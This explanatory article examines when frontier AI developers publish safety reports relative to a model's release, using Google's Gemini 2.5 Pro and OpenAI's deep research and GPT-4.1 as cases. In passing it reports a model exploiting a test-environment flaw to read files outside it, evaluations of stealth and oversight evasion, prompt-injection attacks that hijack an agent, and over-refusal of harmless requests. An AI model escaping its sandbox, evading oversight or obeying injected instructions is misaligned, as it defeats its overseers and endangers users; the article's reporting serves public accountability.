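# When frontier AI developers publish safety reports: before, at or after a model's release

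## What a safety report is and when a model counts as released

A safety report is a public document in which an AI developer describes the risks it tested a model for, what the tests found and which safeguards it added. Developers of frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, usually publish one for a major launch and call it a system card or a model card. These reports range from a few pages to more than two hundred. Developers have published some on launch day and others weeks later, and for some models they have published none. Whether a report came late depends on when the model was released, which often has no single date because a model tends to reach its developer's staff, outside testers, paying customers and the general public on different days.

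### What a report contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a recent example of a longer report. The two names refer to one model with two sets of safeguards. Much of the card covers ordinary capability tests in areas such as software engineering, mathematics and computer use. Other sections cover dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure how much the model could help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

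Anthropic based the safeguards on findings like these. Fable 5.1, the version open to everyone, has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Because the model had become better at hacking, Anthropic set the filters cautiously enough that they also stop some harmless requests. The card also includes outside testing. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, found results consistent with Anthropic's view that the model poses a low risk of speeding up AI research dangerously. Another tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. Anthropic describes the evaluations as pre-deployment work, so it had most of these findings by launch day and still had to decide when to publish them.

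Developers write safety reports about their own products, which position papers in the field treat as a known weakness. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concedes that developers have reasons to present their systems favorably and to disclose selectively, and recommends outside audits as a partial remedy. Publishing a report earlier gives other people longer to check it but does not make it more candid.

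*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that each released model come with a one- to two-page record, with test results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. OpenAI cited model cards as an inspiration for the system card it appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). That card covered weapons, cyberattacks and the model's ability to copy itself, and OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to help assess such risks.

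### Who reads it, and when they need it

The original case for model cards was partly about timing. Mitchell and colleagues objected that people who wanted to use a model could not understand its effects before deploying it, and that people had discovered systematic errors in commercial face-recognition systems only after the systems were in use. Their intended readers included software developers building products on a model, organizations deciding whether to adopt one, rival model developers, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output.

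These readers need the report at different times. A business wants it before committing to a model, because switching afterwards costs money. An ordinary user wants it by the first use. Someone harmed by a model may consult the report months later to seek a remedy, and for that purpose a report published three weeks late is nearly as useful as one published on time. Rivals can compare their own results with the published ones at any time. Governments also use the report for policymaking, which is slower. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that greater transparency lets consumers, the public and future policymakers make better-informed decisions.

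Independent researchers and commentators do much of the close reading of safety reports. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September card on the forum LessWrong, concentrates on what has changed, because such cards now arrive so often. Another forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" stands for state of the art), urges more people outside the companies to read system cards in full within days of release. Its authors were embarrassed at how long they had taken to notice the gap they were writing about. Two hundred pages take time to read, so even when a report appears on release day, hardly anyone has absorbed it when the public first gets the model.

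### The stages of a launch

**Internal use.** A developer's own staff normally use a model before anyone else does. Anthropic made a first version of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, available internally on February 24, 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Before doing so, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its own systems. This was the first time it had arranged such a review.

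A model can stay at this stage for a while. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers voiced security concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (Beaumont, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left open a further delay, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). A reporting duty that begins at release does not apply during such delays.

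That is one reason to measure a report's timing from the start of internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that if companies report only when they release something, some internal uses, such as continuing AI research, may never appear in any report. It describes reporting on a fixed schedule as one alternative. But a model is still changing when staff first get access, which makes that date a difficult starting point for the model's own safety report. Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview, whereas most of the evaluations in the card concern the final one. Versions can differ a lot. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4 with the one it launched and found the launch version much safer in most cases, so a report on the early version alone would not have described the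 model the public received.

Next, or at the same time, the developer gives outside specialists access to the model for testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the dates of such tests. METR received a first version of OpenAI's GPT-5 on July 10, 2025 and had preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

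Giving testers access before launch should not count as release. If it did, a developer could shorten its apparent delay by inviting fewer testers. California law also excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model from its definition of "deploy". But the testers' schedule limits how early a complete report can come out. For GPT-5, OpenAI could have published a report containing even METR's preliminary results at most six days before the launch, unless it had moved the launch.

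In a **preview release**, the developer opens the model to the public or to paying users but labels it experimental or not final. Most disagreement about whether a report is late begins with these releases. On its *Model cards* index page, Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, notes that Gemini 2.0 Pro came out "as an experimental model only" and lists no card for it. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies, records Google's stated practice of publishing one detailed technical report per model family, with the next to follow once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. Under that practice, a preview release does not make the detailed report due.

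A developer may still change a preview in response to what users find, and a report on it could quickly go out of date, which is a reason to wait. But the preview label covers what the developer promises about stability and support, and doesn't affect who can send the model a request or what they can do with the answer.

**General availability** is the point at which the developer declares the model final and supports it for ordinary use. The date is usually easy to find, but it applies to a particular version with particular safeguards. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes certain high-risk requests to a weaker model. The September pair also shared identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but everyone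 could use Fable 5.1 while only vetted people and organizations could get direct access to Mythos 5.1. The same underlying model can therefore be generally available in one version and restricted in another on the same day. A developer can also postpone general availability for as long as it likes, which makes it easier for its safety report to appear on time when measured against this date.

After launch, the developer may retrain the model, loosen or tighten its safeguards, or give new groups access. If a substantial change makes the original report misleading, it is reasonable to publish a new one. A small fix doesn't warrant a new report, but there is no obvious line between a small fix and a substantial change.

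Developers also revise reports after publishing them. Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 twice in the month of its release. Sixteen days after launch, it changed the summary's description of alignment risk (the risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions) from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. Such revisions are welcome, but they can obscure when a report was first published. The dated entries on Google DeepMind's list show when the company last updated each card, so readers cannot tell from the list alone whether a card was on time.

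### Possible dates for a report, and the reporting lag

Before release, a developer can give the report to a regulator but not to the public. It can also publish the report before release, on release day, afterwards, or never. It can combine these options, for instance by giving a government the details in advance and the public a shorter version at launch.

The earlier a safety report is available, the more its readers can affect. A regulator that has the report before launch can ask for changes, and can require them if the law allows. Members of the public who read it in advance can object or prepare, but can't veto the release. From release day onward, readers can decide whether and how to use the model, and critics can press for fixes, but people are already using it. The range also includes models whose developers never publish a report. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New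 Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material, includes an audit of public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Several of the most popular, including Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma, had no public model card. The audit covered only documents, and the paper warns against inferring that these products have no safeguards.

A simple measure makes launches comparable. The reporting lag is the number of days between a model's first public availability and its first published safety report:

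reporting lag = date of first published report − date of first public availability

The lag is zero if the report comes out on release day, positive if it comes out later and negative if it comes out earlier. If a model never gets a report, the lag keeps growing.

The lag between a model's release and its safety report depends on which event counts as the release. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. It dated the safety report April 7, when it offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The report therefore came 42 days after internal use began and on the same day as the partner release. The lag can't be calculated from general availability, because Anthropic decided against making the model generally available. Strictly, it can't be calculated under the definition above either, because access for chosen partners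 is not public availability.

If a model has an open preview, whether its safety report is early or late can depend on which date counts as its release. Suppose a developer opens a preview on March 1, publishes its report on April 10 and declares general availability on June 1. The report is 40 days late if counted from the preview, but 52 days early if counted from general availability. The definition used here counts from the preview because that is when members of the public can first use the model and run into its faults. The measure is crude, since it treats a two-page card the same as a complete one.

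### What developers promised in 2023 and 2024

Before any law set a deadline, the main public promises were voluntary. In July 2023, several AI companies agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), whose sixth commitment was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

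The commitment sets no date for publishing a report. It also doesn't define "significant" or "public release", so a developer could maintain that an experimental preview falls outside it. It covers only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, nearly every later flagship model qualifies. But if the frontier moves as new models come out, a developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model that only equals the best of its day.

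The surrounding language provides the best textual argument for publishing no later than release. The introduction describes a duty to make sure products are safe *before* introducing them to the public, and lists publishing the results of risk assessments as part of that duty. The sixth commitment also rests on the idea that users should understand the known limits of the systems they use, which is hard to do if the report comes out after they have started using them. This is a fair reading of the purpose, but a company that published its report two months after release could still say that it had published one.

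Sixteen companies signed the next set of promises at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These promises are wider in scope than the previous set because they cover models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them. One of the current best practices the companies agreed to implement is "to publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and appropriate and inappropriate uses. In paragraph VII, they also promise "public transparency" about how they carry out their risk assessments and other safety commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion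 to the benefit to society. Companies should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

The Seoul text does set deadlines for other commitments. Companies must assess risks before deploying a model, and they had until the following summit, in France in early 2025, to publish a safety framework, the standing policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. The reporting clauses set no deadline. The text also calls for risk assessment "before and during training", as appropriate, but sets no date for disclosure at that stage. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considered who should be told what that early. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported critics' charge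 that Google had broken its 2023 and 2024 promises with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither set of promises specified a date by which the missing report was due.

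## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro: a public preview with no report

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), introduced it as the company's most intelligent model and gave its scores in mathematics, science and coding, but did not mention safety tests. Google published a short model card 22 days after the launch, the results of the dangerous-capability tests 34 days after the launch, and a full technical report in June. Its main defense was that the March release was experimental, and critics answered that the whole public could use it.

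### From launch to general availability

Google called the March version Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. On launch day, developers could use it in Google AI Studio, a website for testing and building on Google's models, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini chatbot. On March 28, Google (2025) told customers of Workspace, its office software, that the model was available to them in the chatbot too. A day later Google gave it to everyone, including free users. The company explained in a post that Android Authority (2025) reproduced that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

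In early April, Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* announced a paid "public preview" that let developers send the model many more requests. The free experimental version stayed open with lower limits. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, called it "our most in demand" model, and The Decoder (2025) reported that demand from developers had risen by more than 80 percent in a month. The experimental and preview versions were the same model, which Google confirmed in May when it changed the name "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)" in the model card.

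Google published the card on April 16. According to TIME, Google replaced it on April 28 with a 17-page version that included the dangerous-capability results. Google released a revised model on May 6 and updated the card again by May 9. The model became generally available in June, and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, dates the longer technical report to late that month.

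Counted from March 25, the reporting lag is 22 days. Counted from general availability, the same card was about two months early.

### What each document added

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, has seven numbered pages and a cover, though press reports described it as six pages long. Much of it covers training data, hardware and capability benchmarks. Its only safety results come from five automated tests, with each score given as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said the main safety limitations were that the model refused some harmless requests and that its refusals could sound "preachy".

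Google also listed tests under its safety framework among the kinds of evaluation it used, but published none of their results. These tests cover help with weapons, cyberattacks and similar threats. In the card's opening paragraph, Google promised to publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon".

The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) omits that promise. Its opening paragraph keeps only the commitment to publish a technical report once per model family. By then, Google had already published the dangerous-capability results. It added them to the card on April 28, twelve days after promising them, instead of releasing a separate report.

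Those results cover four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; automated AI research; and deceptive alignment, meaning here a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. For each area, Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google also sets alert thresholds well below these levels as an early warning.

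Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it crossed one alert threshold, for Cyber Uplift 1. A model reaches that level if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. The March model solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones on Google's new cybersecurity benchmark, where the hard tasks match the work of an experienced professional. Google thought revisions over the next few months might reach the critical level, so it began a response plan with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

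The findings in the other areas were more reassuring, though the model still showed some ability. Some of its answers about weapons were more precise and "potentially actionable" than those of earlier models, but it could not take a user through all the difficult steps. On a set of AI research tasks, it averaged roughly 10 to 30 percent of expert performance, though its best attempts sometimes beat the human-written solution. It passed two of five tests of stealth and two of eleven tests of whether it understood its own situation.

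The May card also contains new scores for the five automated safety tests. The table compares the old and new scores, both for the March model. For the three tests of rule violations, a larger decrease is better.

| Automated test (change from Gemini 1.5 Pro) | April 16 card | May 9 card |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in text | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Violations in other languages | −2.1% | −2.14% |
| Violations when responding to images | −4.2% | −0.8% |
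| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6% | +4.3% |

Google attributed the new figures to better evaluations and warned readers not to compare them directly with those in earlier cards. Even so, a reader relying on the April card would have thought the model had improved by 4.2 percent on image requests, when the gain was 0.8 percent on the improved test. This lends some support to the view that developers should take their time, because a rushed report may contain weak measurements. But Google could correct the April figures only because it had published them, and in the meantime readers had some information about the model.

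The June technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the whole family of models, including the smaller Flash versions, and describes their architecture and training in more detail. It reaches the same overall conclusion as the card, that some of 2.5 Pro's dangerous capabilities had increased significantly but none had reached a critical level. The April 28 card was the important safety document for someone deciding whether to use the model.

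### Whether an experimental release needs a report

On April 2, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn). The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental, according to TIME's later summary. She said Google released such versions in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and that it would publish a card when the model went into production. After the card appeared, a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

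The usual reason for waiting to report on a preview is that the model may still change, and Google did change this one. The May version scored higher than the March version on a coding benchmark (75.6 percent against 70.4) and lower on a mathematics benchmark (83.0 against 86.7).

However, Google kept using the March results after it had replaced the March model. It repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests on the May version. It reported no new tests in the other three areas, and inferred from the March model's scores that the May model was unlikely to reach a critical level. A report on the experimental March version would therefore have stayed useful long after that version was replaced.

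Doshi's description of the release as limited is harder to accept. By the time she gave it, Google had opened the model to all users of its chatbot, a group TIME put in the hundreds of millions. Google still limited how many requests free users could send. This slows large-scale misuse, but it does little to protect a person who acts on one bad answer, and it doesn't prevent someone from asking a dangerous question once.

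Google also didn't strictly follow its rule that a card is due at the production launch, and the rule doesn't explain why the card came out on April 16. When the model first came out, Kavukcuoglu wrote that pricing would follow within weeks and would let people use the model "for scaled production use". Google introduced that pricing in early April, with the public preview. If production use began then, it began without a card. If production instead means general availability, Google published the card long before the rule required it.

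Another problem with a rule that exempts experimental releases is that some models, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro, never leave the experimental stage. Google included some of that model's dangerous-capability scores in the 2.5 Pro card for comparison, but by then users had moved on to the newer model.

Google said it had tested the model before release. If all the tests were complete by March 25, the company had results and chose not to publish them yet. Otherwise, the public was using the model before Google knew the results of some tests.

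The available documents support Google's claim that it did ordinary safety testing before release. The April 2 statement referred to internal development evaluations and to assurance evaluations, which staff outside the model's development team carry out to inform release decisions. It did not mention the dangerous-capability tests. In the April card, Google wrote that "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" took place before release, and it included the framework tests in the list that followed. The May card dropped the words "prior to release" from the corresponding sentence, which may be ordinary editing, since that card covers two versions of the model. But neither card gives dates for the dangerous-capability tests.

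Google's framework did not require it to finish these tests before the release. Google bases its alert thresholds on the assumption that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, so that if one model stays below a threshold, models developed before the next round of testing will stay below the critical level. Google wrote in the May card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. The assumption held, and 2.5 Pro reached none. But the model did cross the alert threshold for cyber, so Google could not rely on the same reasoning about cyber for the next version, and it repeated some of the tests. Outsiders learned this more than a month after they got access to the model.

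### The critics' case

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, was the most detailed early critic. When the card came out, he called it "meager" and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" as companies hurried models to market. Kahn and Nolan report that he offered two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of holding back the results until the model reached all Google users.

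The results appeared twelve days later, while the model was still in preview, so Google cannot have been waiting for general availability. If it was waiting until all users of the chatbot had access, it had already passed that point on March 29. The suspicion that testing was incomplete fits the dates better, but Google may just have needed the time to write up and review 17 pages.

Bankston also worried that the phrase "once per model family" might mean Google would stop publishing separate results for versions adapted to particular purposes, which can behave quite differently from the original model. Google has since published separate cards for at least some variants. In May 2025, Google's announcement *Gemini 2.5* described Deep Think, a mode that considers several hypotheses before answering. Google held it back to take "extra time" for frontier safety evaluations and expert advice,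 and the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated August 1. A version that can operate a computer also has its own card.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared the release to selling a car or a plane first and looking into its safety later. The comparison is too strong if Google had done the tests it described. It works better as a complaint about disclosure, because a buyer can't tell an untested car from one whose maker keeps the test results private.

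The dispute resumed in the summer. PauseAI, a campaign group that opposes the current pace of AI development, demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office. *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the demonstration as PauseAI's biggest yet. On August 29 the group's British branch, PauseAI UK, published an open letter from 60 UK lawmakers to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories from more than ten parties, including Des Browne, a former defense secretary, and some members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies and had chosen Google because it was close by.

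The signatories accused Google of failing to honor the Seoul commitments. Their central argument was about the word "deployed". Calling a model experimental, they wrote, does not remove the developer's obligations, because once anyone on the internet can use a system "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible;
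- publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each release, which governments and outside groups tested the model and when.

The lawmakers have the stronger argument about what counts as deployment, since the public faces the same risks whatever Google calls the release. Their letter is weaker on what followed, because it mentions only a "minimal" card that appeared "a month later" and omits the 17-page version and the June technical report, both of which Google had published well before August. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing reports, so a late one violates at most the text's purpose.

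The charge about outside testers is better supported. In paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longer card mentioned outside testers but named none. Google first identified some of them in August, about five months after launch, in reply to TIME: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and three private groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

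Google replied to the letter by repeating that it was fulfilling its public commitments. A spokesperson said that Google's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" as part of the development process. But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI, the British government's testing body, only after the March 25 release. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so this was not a clear breach. Google's reply, as reported by TIME and Nolan, did not define deployment or give a timeline for future reports.

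### Google's record since

Google published the model card for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, on time. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, linked to the card in a post on release day. A reader commenting on thezvi, a newsletter about AI, credited Google with doing better than with 2.5, because this time the safety results came with the model. Google also offered Gemini 3 Pro to developers as a preview, so it could have delayed the card under the reasoning it had used in the spring.

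The 2026 launches for which both dates are available follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind's list shows when each model card was last updated, and a card can't have been first published after that date. If the update date matches the release date, the card was therefore published no later than the release.

| Model | Release | Date on card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 (preview) | November 18, 2025 |
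| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 (general availability) | May 19, 2026 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | June 30, 2026 (preview) | August 27, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | September 2, 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 (general availability) | October 13, 2026 |

Google's June 30 release note announcing the public preview of Gemini Omni Flash, a model that generates and edits video, referred developers to its model card. The card's August date, which makes the model look like an exception with a gap of 58 days, therefore appears to reflect a later revision.

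Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give the release date for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model was the first of four Flash models, the smaller and cheaper members of the Gemini family, that Google released in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Version 3.8 came three weeks after version 3.7. All four have model cards, and for 3.5 and 3.8 the card and release dates match exactly. Google was evidently able to have a card ready despite the rapid launches, at least for models that differed only modestly from the ones before.

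Gemini 4 Argon is a more demanding case because Google introduced it in October 2026 as its most capable model for complex coding, mathematics and science. Its model card is dated the day it became generally available. If Google had opened a public preview earlier, the lag would be measured from the preview's release.

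## OpenAI's deep research and GPT-4.1: a late report and a missing one

OpenAI drew similar criticism twice in early 2025. It began selling deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on February 2 and published the system card 23 days later. On April 14 it released GPT-4.1 to software developers and said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". OpenAI accepted that it should publish a report on deep research and disagreed with its critics only about when, but it denied that GPT-4.1 required one.

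### Deep research: on sale before its card

Deep research is an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps on its own. A user asks a question and gets a report with citations 5 to 30 minutes later. The tool runs on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing deep research* (2025), reports that the tool scored 26.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. That was about twice the score of any other model listed, though only deep research could browse the web during the test.

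OpenAI first offered the tool to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month and could make up to 100 requests. It wrote on the launch page that it would do "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks and, if the checks met its standards, would offer the tool in about a month to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. A day later it added a note to the page saying that, after testing and internal reviews, it had rated the early version of o3 as Medium risk and would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users".

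On February 7, OpenAI promised in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) to publish the deep research system card "before we expand access". It had opened the tool to Pro users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area two days earlier, so by "expand" it evidently meant cheaper subscriptions, not more countries. The card is dated February 25, and Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025) reports that Plus users began getting access the same day.

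Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked OpenAI about the missing card. He reported in *We're in Deep Research* (2025) that the company thought it had to share safety information only when it released a new model to Plus users, free users or developers, and not when it released one to Pro subscribers alone. It still ran its internal safety tests before a limited release.

This is a better reason for waiting than Google's "experimental" label, because a high price and a monthly quota do keep usage down. Mowshowitz partly sympathized with the idea that a slow tool with few users was mostly harmless. But he pointed out that anyone could pay the $200, so the limits did little to address the biggest worries. The price is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious attack.

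Mowshowitz also quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who supported releasing models in stages but added that this "doesn't mean 'anything goes as long as it's 200/month'". Brundage could not tell from the February 2 launch page whether OpenAI had done any red teaming (adversarial testing). The web page for OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) lists external red teaming among the work done before release, so OpenAI could have mentioned it at launch.

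### What the card added

In the full *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the model Medium in all four areas it tracked: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No earlier OpenAI model had reached Medium in cybersecurity. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules then allowed it to deploy a model. The February 3 note had given only the overall rating.

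OpenAI based the cybersecurity rating on hacking contests. Without web access and with several attempts at each challenge, the model solved 82 percent of the high-school challenges, 55 percent of the college ones and 47 percent of the professional ones. It scored higher with web access, but OpenAI found that this was mainly because the model had looked up published solutions. The company concluded that the contests were much simpler than real attacks and that the release did not pose a significant risk to the general public.

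The biology findings were more worrying. OpenAI judged its models to be "on the cusp" of giving novices real help in making known biological threats. It would rate a model that could do so High, and it expected models to reach that level soon. It encouraged others to prepare, for instance by strengthening physical security for dangerous materials. It also said that preparing for higher risk required informing the world about the new hacking abilities, "including through this card". If the card was partly a warning, publishing it late left people less time to act on it.

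But 23 days was a small part of the time available, at least in cybersecurity, because OpenAI did not apply safeguards for High capability in that area to a general-purpose model until about a year later, when it published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

The first customers had a more immediate use for the card, which included tests of prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page hijack an agent. OpenAI's safeguards cut the success rate of the most effective kind of attack it tested from 18.5 percent to 2.6 percent. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests and warned that some risk remained. Deep research can also read uploaded files, so a Pro subscriber deciding whether to give it confidential documents would have wanted that warning in the first week.

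OpenAI said in the card that its testing had shown ways to improve its methods, and that it had taken time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". So some of the published results may not have existed at launch on February 2. But OpenAI wrote that it had done its dangerous-capability evaluations before launch. It could have published those results on launch day and added the rest later.

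### Why OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no card

OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 only through its API, which developers use to build its models into their own products. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* includes a statement in which OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo explained the missing report by saying that GPT-4.1 is "not a frontier model."

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller explanation a month later, quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025). He wrote that GPT-4.1 did not introduce new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound or video) or new ways of interacting with a model, and that it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He called the safety considerations "substantial" but different from those for frontier models.

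The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* give this some support. The table compares GPT-4.1 with earlier OpenAI models, in percent.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot, whole-file format (coding exercises) | 51.6 | 30.7 | – | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
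| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |

GPT-4.1 trailed the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini in science, mathematics and one of the coding tests. But it beat every other model in the table on SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, and OpenAI advertised it as "a leading model for coding". Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model therefore depends on which skills count.

The comparison with o3 was also hard for outsiders to check at the time. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* came out on April 16, two days after GPT-4.1. Until then, the closest thing to a report on it was the deep research card, which covered an early version of o3 adapted for browsing.

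If OpenAI has judged a stronger model safe enough to release, a weaker one probably won't give people dangerous new abilities. But this doesn't show that the weaker model's safeguards work. OpenAI explained in the o3 card that its reasoning models can think through the company's safety policies before answering a risky request. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so o3's record of refusing such requests is little evidence of how GPT-4.1 would respond.

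In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often. A system card would not necessarily have made GPT-4.1 safer, since GPT-4o and o4-mini both had one, but developers could have learned of the weakness from it four months earlier.

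SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, examined GPT-4.1 within weeks because OpenAI had not published a safety report. It found the model three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding flaws, but without a safety report, developers had no official results to compare with SplxAI's.

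### The objections

Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a safety report more important, since a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk. This is a good reason to test the model, but it doesn't fully answer OpenAI's argument, because OpenAI was comparing GPT-4.1 with o3 rather than with the model it improved on.

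Mowshowitz made a narrower case in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* (2025). He thought the model added very little risk and assumed that OpenAI's safety staff were busy with o3 and o4-mini. But he noted that a faster, cheaper model can make some harmful uses practical for the first time, even if it is no more intelligent. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 mini, the middle of the three sizes, matched or beat GPT-4o on intelligence tests at 83 percent lower cost. He also had no way to know whether OpenAI had applied its usual safeguards. He would have accepted one sentence saying that the company had run its tests and found no added risk, but he couldn't find one.

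OpenAI's earlier practice also makes the exemption look improvised. The cards listed in its February update for an image generator, a video generator and a web-browsing agent fit Heidecke's point about new modalities and ways of interacting. But OpenAI had also published a card for o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, and its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) covered a research preview that the company found was not significantly riskier than existing models. GPT-4.1, a supported product without a safety report, then replaced GPT-4.5 in the API, and OpenAI advised developers to switch to it.

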